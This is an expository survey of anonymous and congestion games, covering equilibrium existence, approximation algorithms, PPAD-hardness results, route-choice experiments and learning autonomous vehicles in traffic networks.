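Suppose 60% of drivers are at home and 40% are in town, and a tenth of each group acts in each step (b = 0.1). Drivers at home leave with probability 0.5 when they act, drivers in town return with probability 0.25, and idle drivers stay where they are. The share at home then falls to 0.6 − 0.1 · 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 0.4 · 0.25 = 58%. The formula uses the same b for every state, so it would need adjusting if drivers at home were less likely to act than drivers in town.

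Yang proves that there is exactly one mean-field equilibrium, however many players act at a time, if rewards and movements are Lipschitz and crowding makes a state sufficiently less attractive, among other conditions. In a game with N players, nobody can gain more than C/√N by deviating from this equilibrium, for some constant C, provided that one player's movements don't depend too strongly on everyone else's. C depends on the number of steps but not on how many players act in each step. When players act one at a time, it takes more steps for everyone to get a turn.

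In one experiment, 100 players each chose one of five resources. A player's reward was the resource's value, between 0.5 and 1.5, minus the square of the share of players using it. Yang varied how many players chose at once, from one to all 100. The learned policy gave players an average reward between 1.109 and 1.158 in every case. Players who took whatever looked best at the moment did about as well when they chose one at a time, averaging 1.107. When they all chose at once, they got only 0.5 each because they all picked the most valuable resource.

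These averages don't show whether the players reached an equilibrium. In equilibrium, all the resources in use are about equally rewarding, and everyone gets about 1.11. An average of 1.158 is better for the group, but it means some players could have gained by switching resources.

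## How hard equilibria remain to compute

For a hundred players with two actions, each reward table has only 200 entries, because Ana cares how many others are on the bridge but not who they are. An equilibrium is still a list of a hundred probabilities, one for each player. This list can't be shortened in the same way, because Ana, Ben and Chloe have different tastes and may each need a different strategy.

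Checking such a list is quick, since the dynamic program gives each player's count distribution, but finding one is hard. Symmetric games are an exception, because they always have an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. That leaves only k − 1 unknowns, and Chen and colleagues note that an exact equilibrium can then be found in *polynomial time*, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

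Pure equilibria are also easy to find if there are few actions. With two actions, we can try every possible number x of players who take the first. A player who takes the first action sees x − 1 others taking it, and a player who takes the second sees x. For each player, we can then look up which actions they would accept, meaning they wouldn't gain by switching. There is an equilibrium with x players taking the first action if everyone accepts at least one action, at least x players accept the first, and at most x accept only the first. With a hundred players, there are only 101 values of x to try. Goldberg and Turchetta report that the problem stays easy for any fixed number of actions but becomes hard if the number of actions grows in proportion to the number of players.

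Many anonymous games have no pure equilibrium, and the probabilities in a mixed one can be irrational, as in Goldberg and Turchetta's three-player example. No computer can write such probabilities as fractions, so most researchers look for ε-Nash equilibria instead. We assume below that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### Searching through count distributions

Suppose we round every probability to a multiple of 0.1. A hundred players with two actions then have 11^100, or about 10^104, possible lists of strategies. But if two players swap strategies, the distribution of counts that everyone else faces stays the same. So we only need to list how many players use each of the 11 probabilities, which leaves about 5 × 10^13 cases. In each case, we work out which of the 11 strategies are nearly optimal for each player, and then try to match players to strategies.

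Daskalakis and Papadimitriou based their first *approximation scheme* on this idea in 2007. Such a scheme finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in polynomial time for every fixed ε > 0. They proved that a two-action game always has an ε-Nash equilibrium in which all probabilities are multiples of ε². Some players' probabilities have to be rounded up and others down, because if a hundred players all rounded 0.504 down to 0.5, the expected number choosing that action would fall by 0.4.

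This works because very different lists of strategies can produce almost the same count distribution. As Chen and colleagues explain, the players always fall into a few groups, and the count from each group approximately follows a Poisson or a normal distribution, which depends on only one or two numbers. A limited set of count distributions, called a *cover*, can therefore come close to every possible one. Searching the cover is enough because similar count distributions give similar expected rewards.

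The search can still take far too long in practice. For ε = 0.1, the probabilities are multiples of 0.01, and a hundred players can divide among the 101 possible values in about 9 × 10^58 ways. In general, the running time is on the order of N^(c/ε²), where N is the number of players and c is a constant. Daskalakis reduced this in 2008 by showing that there is always an ε-Nash equilibrium in which either at most about 1/ε³ players randomise or all who randomise use the same strategy. This removes 1/ε² from the exponent of N.

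Daskalakis and Papadimitriou also extended their scheme to any fixed number of actions. All of these algorithms try the same candidates in every game and use the reward tables only to check them. They proved that any algorithm of this kind takes time exponential in 1/ε. For two actions, they found a faster algorithm that uses the tables to guide the search, but Goldberg and Turchetta put its running time at N^7 or more, even for a fixed ε.

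Cheng, Diakonikolas and Stewart reached much smaller errors in 2017. According to Liu, they showed that for any fixed number of actions and any fixed α > 0, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an equilibrium with error N^(−1+α). With N = 1,000 players and α = 0.1, the error is about 0.002.

They also showed that reducing the error slightly below 1/N would be a much bigger achievement. A polynomial-time algorithm with error N^(−1−α), for even one α > 0, would give a *fully polynomial* approximation scheme, whose running time is polynomial in 1/ε as well as in the size of the game.

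We can see why by adding dummy players. Suppose an algorithm achieves error N^(−1.5), and we want an error of about 0.01 in a game with 100 commuters. We add 9,900 dummies, making 10,000 players in total. Each dummy gets 1 for taking the ring road and 0 for anything else, and we adjust the real commuters' tables so that 9,900 cars on the ring road don't count. The algorithm's error is now one in a million, so each dummy leaves the ring road with at most that probability. The chance that any of them leaves is at most 1%, so they hardly affect the real commuters. This argument fails with an error of 1/N, because then one dummy on average could leave the ring road.

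### Finding an equilibrium from a few rewards

Goldberg and Turchetta study how many entries of the reward tables an algorithm must look up. A two-action game has 2N² entries, and finding an exact equilibrium can require all of them. For an approximate equilibrium, they give a randomised algorithm that looks up about N^(3/2) entries, ignoring logarithmic factors, and achieves an error of order N^(−1/4). With 10,000 players, it would look up roughly a million of the 200 million entries and have an error of around 0.1.

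Their algorithm builds on a simpler one for Lipschitz rewards. To see why such games are easy, look for a number x with two properties:

- when x others take the first action, at least x players prefer it;
- when x + 1 others take it, at most x players prefer it.

A binary search finds such an x for 10,000 players in about 14 steps. If no such x exists, nearly everyone prefers the first action even when all the others take it, so those players can take it. Otherwise, x players are assigned the first action, starting with those who prefer it in both cases and continuing with those who prefer it in one. Everyone's action is then optimal for a count that differs from the true one by at most two. With Lipschitz rewards and a large population, a difference of two players changes rewards very little, so this assignment is nearly a pure equilibrium.

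If rewards jump at a threshold, occasional random mistakes by players can smooth out the jump. Suppose each of 10,000 players takes the wrong action with probability 0.1. The number of players choosing an action then has a standard deviation of 30, and one more player choosing it changes the chance of crossing any threshold by at most about 0.013. The mistakes lower each player's expected reward by at most 0.1.

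In self-anonymous games, where rewards depend only on the overall totals, finding an approximate equilibrium requires no lookups. Goldberg and Turchetta prove that if everyone chooses uniformly at random, the error is at most of order 1/√N. For example, if 101 people each vote by tossing a coin, one vote decides the result only when the other hundred split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time. Someone who cares only about the result therefore gains at most 0.04 by voting for their preferred side instead of tossing a coin.

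This shows that approximate equilibria can be unrealistic, since few real electorates vote at random. It also doesn't make self-anonymous games easy to solve at smaller errors, because a fully polynomial approximation scheme for self-anonymous games with two actions would give one for all two-action anonymous games.

### PPAD and End-of-Line

The usual theory of hard problems is about yes-or-no questions, such as whether a timetable without clashes exists. Every finite game has an equilibrium, so the answer to whether one exists is always yes, and the difficulty is finding it. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined *PPAD*, a class of search problems that always have a solution.

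The standard problem for the class PPAD is *End-of-Line*, which links strings of r zeros and ones into lines. Each string has at most one previous string and at most one next string. The string 00…0 has a next string but no previous one, so it starts a line. That line can't loop back on itself, because 00…0 has no previous string and no other string has more than one. Since there are finitely many strings, the line must end. The task is to find that end, or either end of any other line.

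With r = 2, the line might go from 00 to 10 to 01 and stop, making 01 the answer, while room 11 isn't connected to any other room. With r = 100, there are about 10^30 rooms, and following the line could take almost as many steps. The input is two circuits that calculate the previous and next room from a room's number, not a list of all the signs. Studying the circuits might reveal a shortcut, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.

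A problem belongs to PPAD if we can translate it into End-of-Line in polynomial time and translate the answer back. It is *PPAD-complete* if we can also translate End-of-Line into it in the same way. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would therefore let us solve all of them in polynomial time. Researchers have proved that finding equilibria of two-player games to high accuracy is PPAD-complete, as *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2017) recounts. The classic algorithm for these games, by Lemke and Howson, follows a line like the one in End-of-Line and can take exponential time.

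Two-player games with a common action set are anonymous, so finding an equilibrium in anonymous games with many actions is as hard as in those two-player games. The difficulty is harder to determine for games with many players and few actions.

### How counts can identify individuals

Chen and colleagues prove hardness by translating pairwise-additive games, for which finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, into anonymous ones. In a pairwise-additive game, Ana's reward may depend on what Chloe does but not on what Ben does. An anonymous game doesn't allow this, because Ana's reward can depend only on her own action and how many other players choose each action.

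The way around this is to have Ben and Chloe randomise at different rates, which then work like name tags. Suppose Ben leaves the ring road on 10% of mornings and Chloe on 0.1%. On those mornings, Ben takes the bridge with probability x and Chloe with probability y, and otherwise they take the tunnel. Two averages of the counts are

- E₁, the expected number on the bridge, which is 0.1x + 0.001y;
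- E₂, the same but counting only mornings when both have left the ring road, which is 0.0001(x + y).

Solving for y gives

y = (1000 · E₂ − E₁)/0.099.

Both averages depend only on the counts, so we can build this formula into Ana's reward table.

| Others on the bridge | Others in the tunnel | Ana's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −10.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 10,091 |
| 2 | 0 | 20,182 |

Her expected reward is exactly y, so it depends on Chloe's choice between bridge and tunnel but not on Ben's. If Ben and Chloe each left the ring road on 10% of mornings, E₁ and E₂ would both be multiples of x + y, and no table could separate Chloe's choice from Ben's.

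The large entries make the method fragile. To bring all rewards into the range from 0 to 1, we must divide them by about 20,000. Even the largest possible change in y then changes Ana's expected reward by only 0.00005. In an equilibrium with an error larger than this, she could ignore Chloe completely.

The game also has to make the players use these different rates, which it can do because each player's count leaves out that player. Suppose Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eve choose between the bridge and the tunnel, and each is indifferent when a certain expected number of the others take the bridge: 1.0 for Ben, 1.7 for Chloe, 1.3 for Dev and 1.4 for Eve. In an equilibrium where all four randomise, each must be indifferent, so all four expected numbers must hold. Their sum, 5.4, counts each driver's probability of taking the bridge three times, so the expected total on the bridge is 5.4/3 = 1.8. Ben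 therefore takes the bridge with probability 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8, and Chloe, Dev and Eve take it with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou used this idea in a game with three types of player.

### Which errors are hard to reach

In Chen and colleagues' construction, player i uses two special actions with a total probability of about 1/B^i, where B grows exponentially with the number of players. The choice between these two actions encodes the information, like the choice between bridge and tunnel above. Later players use them so rarely that their information is lost unless the equilibrium is extremely accurate. The construction shows that with seven or more actions, finding an equilibrium with error 2^(−N^c) is PPAD-complete for every fixed c > 0.

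Liu proves the same for two actions, which is harder because a player with two actions has only one free probability, and it can't both identify the player and carry a message. Liu encodes each message in a pair of players and adds a third whose probability compensates for the pair's effect on later players. The reward tables are simple. One action always gives 1/2, and for all but two players, the other gives a constant reward except at five or fewer counts.

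Liu also shows that, with three actions, finding an exact equilibrium is as hard as in general games with three or more players. The relevant complexity class, *FIXP*, covers problems that ask for an exact fixed point of a function built from basic arithmetic, minimums and maximums. Finding strategies close to those in an exact equilibrium is equally hard if the required distance is part of the input.

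Players can have little to gain by switching actions and still be far from any equilibrium. Suppose one road always takes 20 minutes and another always takes a second longer. If everybody takes the slower road, nobody can save more than a second by switching, but in the only equilibrium everybody takes the faster road.

Liu shows that if End-of-Line is as hard as many researchers believe, hardness extends to errors that are small but not exponentially small. Finding an equilibrium with error 1/N in a three-action game would then take at least about N^(log N) time, which grows faster than any fixed power of N.

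The proof turns an End-of-Line problem with a description of length M into a game with roughly 2^√M players. Then log N is about √M, so if End-of-Line takes about 2^M steps, this equals

2^((log N)²) = N^(log N).

The square root comes from arranging the name tags in a grid. To convey one player's message, a reward must be unaffected by small changes in everyone else's strategy. If the tags lie on a line, this requires a polynomial whose degree grows with the number of players, and high degrees lead to enormous table entries. With three actions, each player has two free probabilities, so the tags can form a grid. Picking out one of a hundred players then means picking one of ten rows and one of ten columns, which requires a much lower degree. This makes the table entries smaller, so the messages can still be read despite larger errors.

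Known algorithms achieve error 1/N in *quasi-polynomial* time, in which the exponent of N grows like a power of log N. Finding an equilibrium with this error is therefore unlikely to be PPAD-complete, because End-of-Line would then have a quasi-polynomial algorithm too. Together with the algorithm of Cheng and colleagues, Liu's bound puts the limit of polynomial time at 1/N for games with three or more actions. The bound also rules out a fully polynomial approximation scheme for these games, but it doesn't cover games with two actions.

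### The assumption behind the 1/N bound

Liu assumes the *exponential time hypothesis for PPAD*, named after a 1999 hypothesis about a different problem, 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that they satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. The 1999 hypothesis was that this takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0.

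In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that refute it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) proves that the exponent grows more slowly than n. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

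This matters for equilibria because End-of-Line can be written as a 3-SAT problem. Use one variable for each bit of a room number and one for each gate in the circuits that check whether the room is the end of a line. A few short conditions per gate ensure that the gate's variable has the right value. The number of variables is then at most proportional to M, the length of the description. By fixing the bits of the room number one at a time, the new algorithm finds an end in time

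2^(O(M · log log M / √(log M))).

The new algorithm doesn't contradict the PPAD hypothesis, which is weaker than the original one. The PPAD hypothesis requires End-of-Line to take time 2^(Ω̃(M)), where the tilde means that the exponent may be smaller than M by any fixed power of log M. It would allow an exponent of M/(log M)³, for example, whereas the new algorithm saves less than a factor of √(log M). For M = 1,000,000, the factor log log M / √(log M) is 0.97 with logarithms to base two, so the exponent shrinks by only about 3%, even before we consider the constant. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, also conclude that the new algorithms don't directly contradict the PPAD hypothesis.

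A stricter hypothesis, that circuits with s gates require time 2^(cs), would now be false. An algorithm would need a larger saving, such as an exponent of M^0.99, to refute the version Liu uses. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, consider it plausible that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any ε > 0. If such an algorithm existed, the PPAD hypothesis would also fail.

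Liu's bound therefore needs no change. If End-of-Line takes time 2^(Ω̃(M)), computing an equilibrium with error 1/N takes time N^(log^(1−o(1)) N). The o(1) term shrinks to zero as N grows and already absorbs the logarithmic factors. But the assumption about End-of-Line is unproved, and a better-known related assumption has just turned out to be false after 27 years. The completeness results don't depend on the End-of-Line assumption.

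The same assumption implies that even approximate equilibria with large errors can be hard to compute when there are many actions. Rubinstein proves that, for some fixed error, finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with n actions takes about n^(log n) time. Deng and colleagues extend this kind of bound to every fixed error below 1, in symmetric games with a fixed number of players that depends on the error. The approximation schemes for anonymous games thus need few actions as well as anonymity.

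### What this means for learners

Rubinstein argues that if a specially designed algorithm can't find an equilibrium, selfish players are even less likely to converge to one. Simulating the players makes this more precise. Suppose a learning rule needed only modest calculation per round and always reached an equilibrium with error 2^(−N^c) in a polynomial number of rounds. A computer could then run the rule for all N players and solve a PPAD-complete problem in polynomial time, so no such rule exists unless the problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. For rules that randomise, we must also assume that randomised algorithms can't solve the problem in polynomial time. Liu's bound at error 1/N covers only deterministic algorithms.

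The hard errors are minute, however. The table shows them for 10,000 drivers whose rewards range over one hour, ignoring constant factors.

| Error | In driving time | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| N^(−1/4) | 6 minutes | about N^(3/2) lookups with two actions |
| N^(−0.9) | 0.9 seconds | polynomial time |
| 1/N | 0.36 seconds | more than polynomial time with three actions, if the PPAD hypothesis holds |
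| 2^(−√N) | about 3 × 10^−27 seconds | PPAD-complete with two actions |

No driver would notice a gain of 0.36 seconds, so these results give little reason to doubt that commuters can get close to an equilibrium. The results are also worst-case, proved with games that contain carefully tuned name tags. Potential games and monotone games have structure that helps simple learning rules converge. No-regret learners can still reach a weaker goal, a coarse correlated equilibrium.

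An equilibrium that is easy to compute may still be hard to learn. Fictitious play never converges in Shapley's three-action game, although a computer can solve that game quickly. The approximation schemes need every player's reward table and assign each player a strategy, whereas commuters choose their own roads without knowing everyone's rewards.

Players who don't know their own tables face another obstacle, which Goldberg and Turchetta illustrate with a two-action game. The first action always gives everyone 1/2. The second gives 0, except that one hidden player gets 1 from it if everyone else takes the first. In the only equilibrium, the hidden player takes the second action and everyone else takes the first. If the hidden player could look up this reward in their own table, they would know at once to take the second action. But if players can learn their rewards only by playing, the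 hidden player must try the second action while everyone else takes the first. If 1,000 players take turns trying it, this takes about 500 rounds on average, and every method needs a number of rounds at least proportional to the number of players.

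## Road traffic and congestion

In 1973 Robert Rosenthal introduced *congestion games*, in which each player chooses a set of resources and incurs a cost for each one. The cost of a resource depends only on how many players use it. In traffic, the resources are *links*, the stretches of road between junctions, and the costs are travel times. The game is anonymous if all drivers can choose from the same routes.

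### Ten drivers and two roads

Suppose ten drivers choose between road A, which takes 2 minutes for each driver on it, and road B, which takes 10 minutes plus one for each driver on it. If x drivers take A, it takes 2x minutes, and the other 10 − x drivers take B, which takes 20 − x minutes.

A driver who moves from A to B would need 21 − x minutes, so drivers on A stay if 2x ≤ 21 − x, that is, if x ≤ 7. A driver who moves from B to A would need 2(x + 1) minutes, so drivers on B stay if 20 − x ≤ 2x + 2, that is, if x ≥ 6. The pure equilibria are therefore the joint actions with six or seven drivers on A. There are 330 of them, because any six or seven of the drivers can be the ones on A.

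| Drivers on A | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Total for all ten | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 128 | 101 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 125 | 95 |
| 6 | 12 | 14 | 128 | 92 |
| 7 | 14 | 13 | 137 | 92 |
| 8 | 16 | 12 | 152 | 95 |

Total travel time is lowest with five drivers on A, but any driver on B can then save three minutes by switching to A. The switch adds two minutes for each of the five drivers already on A and saves one minute for each of the four who remain on B, so the total rises by three minutes.

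The last column is Rosenthal's potential. If nₑ drivers use link e, and the link takes dₑ(n) minutes with n drivers on it, the potential is

P = Σₑ (dₑ(1) + dₑ(2) + … + dₑ(nₑ)).

When a driver switches roads, the sum for the old road loses its last term, which is the driver's old travel time, and the sum for the new road gains a term equal to the new travel time. P therefore changes by exactly as much as the driver's travel time. On a network, the sums change in the same way for every link the driver leaves or joins.

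If drivers switch one at a time, and only when it saves them time, every switch lowers P, so no joint action can recur. There are finitely many joint actions, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium. The argument fails if several drivers switch at once, which is how the thousand drivers in the earlier example could keep swinging between two equal roads.

In *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004) point out that the potential doesn't measure social welfare. In the table, the potential is 92 whether six or seven drivers take A, although the total travel times differ by nine minutes.

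### Drivers who mind traffic differently

The argument still works if drivers, like Ben and Chloe, have fixed preferences for certain roads. It also works if some drivers mind every minute twice as much as others, since that doesn't change which road is best for them. It can fail if one driver minds traffic mainly on the bridge and another mainly in the tunnel.

Milchtaich's cycle of six joint actions, mentioned earlier, shows how. It involves three drivers, Fay, Gus and Hal. Each uses only two roads, a favourite and a backup. Each driver likes the favourite best when no one else is on it, but would rather share the backup than share the favourite.

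| Driver | Favourite | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Fay | ring road | tunnel |
| Gus | bridge | ring road |
| Hal | tunnel | bridge |

Suppose Fay starts in the tunnel, and Gus and Hal on the bridge.

1. Fay moves to the empty ring road.
2. Gus doesn't want to share the bridge, so he joins Fay.
3. Hal moves to the empty tunnel.
4. Fay doesn't want to share the ring road, so she joins Hal.
5. Gus moves to the empty bridge.
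6. Hal doesn't want to share the tunnel, so he joins Gus.

They are now back where they started, and every move was a best response, so no potential can exist. The game still has an equilibrium, with everyone alone on their favourite road. Milchtaich proves that from any starting point, some sequence of at most k · N(N + 1)/2 best responses leads to an equilibrium.

Such cycles are impossible with only two roads, however much drivers' tastes differ. In a cycle, the second road would at some point be at its fullest and the first at its emptiest. The driver who had just moved to the second road would prefer it even then, and so would never want to go back. But a cycle would require that driver to return.

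Differences in drivers' preferences cause more problems on a network. *Complexity of pure nash equilibria in player-specific network congestion games* shows that a pure equilibrium may not exist, and that deciding whether one does is NP-complete, even with two drivers.

### Counting cars on links

Fabrikant and colleagues illustrate the network case with three drivers who travel from S to T through a small network.

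| Link | One driver | Two drivers | Three drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to X | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| S to Y | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| X to T | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Y to T | 1 | 5 | 6 |

If the first driver takes SXYT, the second SXT and the third SYT, their trips take 9, 5 and 9 minutes. The third can switch to SXT and save a minute, which lowers the potential from 18 to 17. The first can then switch to SYT and save two minutes, which lowers it to 15. The trips now take 5, 6 and 6 minutes, and no driver can save time by switching alone.

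This network has three routes, but larger networks can have far too many routes to count the drivers on each. A grid of ten by ten blocks has 220 links and 184,756 shortest routes from one corner to the opposite one. With a hundred drivers, there would be more than 10^365 possible count vectors.

The number of drivers on each link, or *link load*, is a much better summary. A driver's time depends only on the loads along the route, so 220 · 100 = 22,000 delays, one for each link and possible load, are enough for the whole grid. Different route counts can also produce the same link loads, and the differences between them don't affect other drivers. For example, suppose a trip has two stages, each with an upper and a lower road. If one driver takes the upper road twice and another takes the lower road twice, the loads are the same as if both changed roads halfway.

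Link loads can also make it easier to compute an equilibrium. If all drivers have the same origin and destination, Fabrikant and colleagues replace each link with N parallel links that each hold one driver and have delays dₑ(1), dₑ(2), …, dₑ(N). Sending N drivers through this new network with the lowest total delay minimises the potential, and standard algorithms find such a routing in polynomial time. If origins and destinations differ, finding a pure equilibrium is *PLS-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem of finding a solution that no small change can improve. Drivers who switch to better routes one at a time still reach an equilibrium, but in some networks only after exponentially many switches.

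How much a driver needs to know about the loads depends on the shape of the delays. If every delay is linear in the load, rewards are pairwise-additive, so expected loads are enough. Traffic engineers usually assume steeper curves. A standard formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads multiplies the time on an empty link by

1 + 0.15 · (load/capacity)⁴.

A road link with a capacity of 50 cars might take 10 minutes to travel when empty and 11.5 minutes when 50 cars use it every day. If 100 cars use it on half of the days and none on the others, the average load is the same, but the travel time averaged over all days is 22 minutes. If each of 100 drivers instead tosses a coin each day to decide whether to use it, the random variation in the load adds only about five seconds to the 11.5 minutes.

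### Learning from one's own delays

In *Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback*, Cui, Xiong and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of information drivers can get from their own trips. Drivers learn only their total travel time under *bandit feedback*, while *semi-bandit feedback* also tells them the time on each link they used.

Earlier methods for potential games needed a number of rounds that grew at least in proportion to the number of routes. Cui and colleagues avoid this by estimating travel times for links instead of whole routes. In their decentralised method, all drivers keep their strategies fixed for a block of rounds. Each driver uses linear regression to estimate the time on each link from the total times of their own trips. Drivers then shift some probability to the route that looks fastest, and mix in enough exploration to keep the estimates reliable.

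The method guarantees that the most any driver could gain by deviating, averaged over T rounds, shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/6), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes 64 times as many rounds, compared with only four times as many if a central navigation service receives everyone's delays and assigns the routes. The decentralised bound also grows steeply with the size of the game. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing a gain of at most ε takes N^12 · F^12/ε^6 rounds, where F is the number of links. For a hundred drivers on the grid and ε = 1, that is about 10^52 rounds. The actual number may be far lower, but the guarantee is of no practical use at this size.

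In *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games*, Dadi, Panageas and colleagues (2024) presented a method in which halving the allowed error multiplies the number of learning rounds by 32, down from 64. The method also guarantees no regret to each driver who uses it, whatever the others do. On networks without loops, the calculation in each round takes polynomial time.

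Learning takes less computation if a coarse correlated equilibrium is good enough. *Efficient Kernelized Learning in Polyhedral Games Beyond Full-Information* (Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for bandit feedback whose computing time is of order F^4.37 · K^4/ε³, where K is the number of links in the longest route. The earlier bound was F^9 · K^10/ε². For the grid and ε = 0.1, the new bound is smaller by a factor of more than 10^17, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

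The average gain from deviating can be small over many rounds even if the gain is large in some of them. Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026), in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback*, bound the expected gain in every round t. The bound shrinks as t^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many rounds. It applies when all drivers have the same routes, know how many drivers there are, and see both the delay and the load on each link they use, and when delays strictly increase with load.

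The method aims for the equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. If all drivers are forced to share a strategy, the potential is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Without that restriction, drivers can lower it further by specialising in different roads. Michou and colleagues therefore add a penalty,

(ρ/2) · Σᵢ |xᵢ − x̄|²,

where xᵢ lists the probabilities with which driver i uses each link and x̄ is the average over all drivers. If ρ is large enough, the whole function is bowl-shaped, and its lowest point is the shared equilibrium. For linear delays, ρ only has to exceed the largest number of minutes that one more car adds to any link.

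Drivers can't see the average strategy, but they can estimate it from the loads. On days when they use a link, they divide the number of other cars on it by their own probability of using it, and on other days they record zero. Over time, the average of these numbers equals the expected number of other cars on the link.

In the ten-driver example, ρ must exceed 2, and each driver ends up taking A with probability 2/3. Each drive then takes 14 minutes on average, as long as the longest drive in any pure equilibrium. So if six drivers settled on A and four on B, none would do worse and most would do better.

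The penalty can also hurt a driver whose opponents don't use the method. Suppose two drivers choose between two roads that each take one minute per car. If one driver always takes A, the other should always take B. But Michou and colleagues show that a second driver who learns with ρ = 2 ends up on A half the time, because the penalty pulls them toward the first driver's choice.

Road conditions also change from day to day. An accident can close a lane, and accidents are more likely in heavy traffic. Cui and colleagues model this by giving each link a state, but their method for such games needs a central coordinator. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) removes the coordinator. Drivers see the states of the roads and their own costs. If they keep their strategies fixed while they collect data, the bound on the average gain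 from deviating shrinks as T^(−1/4), where T is the number of steps. If they update after every step, it shrinks as T^(−2/15), so halving it takes about 180 times as many steps. Both bounds also include an error that never shrinks, partly because such a game is only approximately a potential game.

### People choosing routes in a laboratory

*Commuters route choice behaviour* (Selten, Chmura and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people reach an equilibrium. In each of twelve sessions, 18 participants, mostly students in Bonn, chose between a main road and a side road 200 times and earned more money for shorter trips. A trip took 6 + 2m minutes on the main road and 12 + 3s minutes on the side road, where m and s are the numbers of drivers on each. In a pure equilibrium, 12 people take the main road and 6 take the side road, and every trip takes 30 minutes.

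| | Saw only their own travel time | Saw the times on both roads |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 6 | 6 |
| Average number on the side road | 5.98 | 6.06 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| Road changes per round | 4.82 | 4.27 |

The averages are almost exactly those of the pure equilibrium, but the traffic never settled. The participants weren't playing the equilibrium in which everyone randomises in the same way either, since that would have put an average of 5.72 people on the side road and produced 72% more road changes.

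These fluctuations increased the total travel time, which is 540 − 6d + 5d² minutes when 6 + d people take the side road. With the standard deviation in the first column of the table, they add about 16 minutes per round, or 0.9 minutes per person. By comparison, the total travel time in the pure equilibrium is only one minute longer than in the best possible split.

Information about both roads produced a statistically significant but small reduction in the fluctuations. Participants who changed roads more often tended to earn less. Selten and colleagues classify 44% of participants as "direct" responders, who tended to change roads after a slow trip. Another 14% were "contrary" and tended to change after a fast trip, perhaps because they expected others to crowd onto the same road. If everyone responded directly, many would leave a slow road together, so a few contrary drivers may help steady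 the traffic.

### Vehicles that learn routes

Self-driving cars could learn routes in a similar way. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) simulated a small network with two routes, where traffic on the shorter route has to yield to traffic from the other. Ten of the 22 human drivers switched to vehicles that learned by trial and error.

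When these vehicles were rewarded only for reducing their own travel time, their trips averaged 62 to 66 seconds under three standard learning algorithms, and the human drivers' trips averaged 64 to 70. The researchers then added a *marginal cost* to the reward, the delay a vehicle causes everyone else, which they calculated by rerunning the same day without that vehicle. Average trips fell to 58 to 59 seconds for the learning vehicles and 51 to 52 for the humans. On this network, the best outcome for the group is also an equilibrium for selfish drivers, so the selfish vehicles did worse because they failed to learn it.

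The equilibrium generally also changes if drivers minimise their marginal cost, which is their own time plus the delay they cause others. The total time the other drivers would take if Ana stayed at home doesn't depend on her route, so if she switches routes, her marginal cost changes by exactly as much as the total time of all drivers. The total time is therefore a potential for this game. In the ten-driver example, each of x drivers on A delays the others by 2(x − 1) minutes in total, and each of y drivers on B delays them by y − 1. If all drivers count these delays, the only pure equilibria have five drivers on A, which minimises the total time.

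Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, tested learning vehicles on simulated street networks of Ingolstadt and Provins. Human drivers first learned their routes and then stopped adjusting. In Ingolstadt, replacing 40% of the human drivers with selfish learning vehicles raised the remaining drivers' travel times by 1.7%. When the vehicles' reward included a marginal cost, the increase was 1.1%, and the vehicles themselves were also faster than the selfish ones.

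Giving the marginal cost more weight helped the human drivers further, but it could make the learning vehicles and the whole system slower. The potential argument only describes where vehicles end up if they improve one at a time, so it doesn't rule out this result when hundreds learn at once. This may be because the marginal cost adds up changes in everybody's travel time, which makes it a much noisier signal than a vehicle's own time.

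### Trucks, departure times and bottlenecks

Real traffic isn't perfectly anonymous. A truck takes up more of the road than a car, so it matters to Ana which one is in front of her. If a truck has the same effect as two cars, she needs to know only the total load, counting each truck as two cars. With ten trucks and ten cars among the other drivers, the load on her road lies between 0 and 30, so she needs 3 · 31 = 93 entries for three roads. If she counted trucks and cars separately, she would need 3 · 11 · 11 = 363 entries.

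Trucks can also prevent a pure equilibrium from existing. Milchtaich constructs a game with three roads and three drivers who have different tastes and whose vehicles count as one, two and three cars. Each driver effectively has two options, left and right, and wants the opposite of what the previous driver in a circle chooses, which is impossible for all three at once. A pure equilibrium always exists if there are only two roads or if all drivers have the same rewards.

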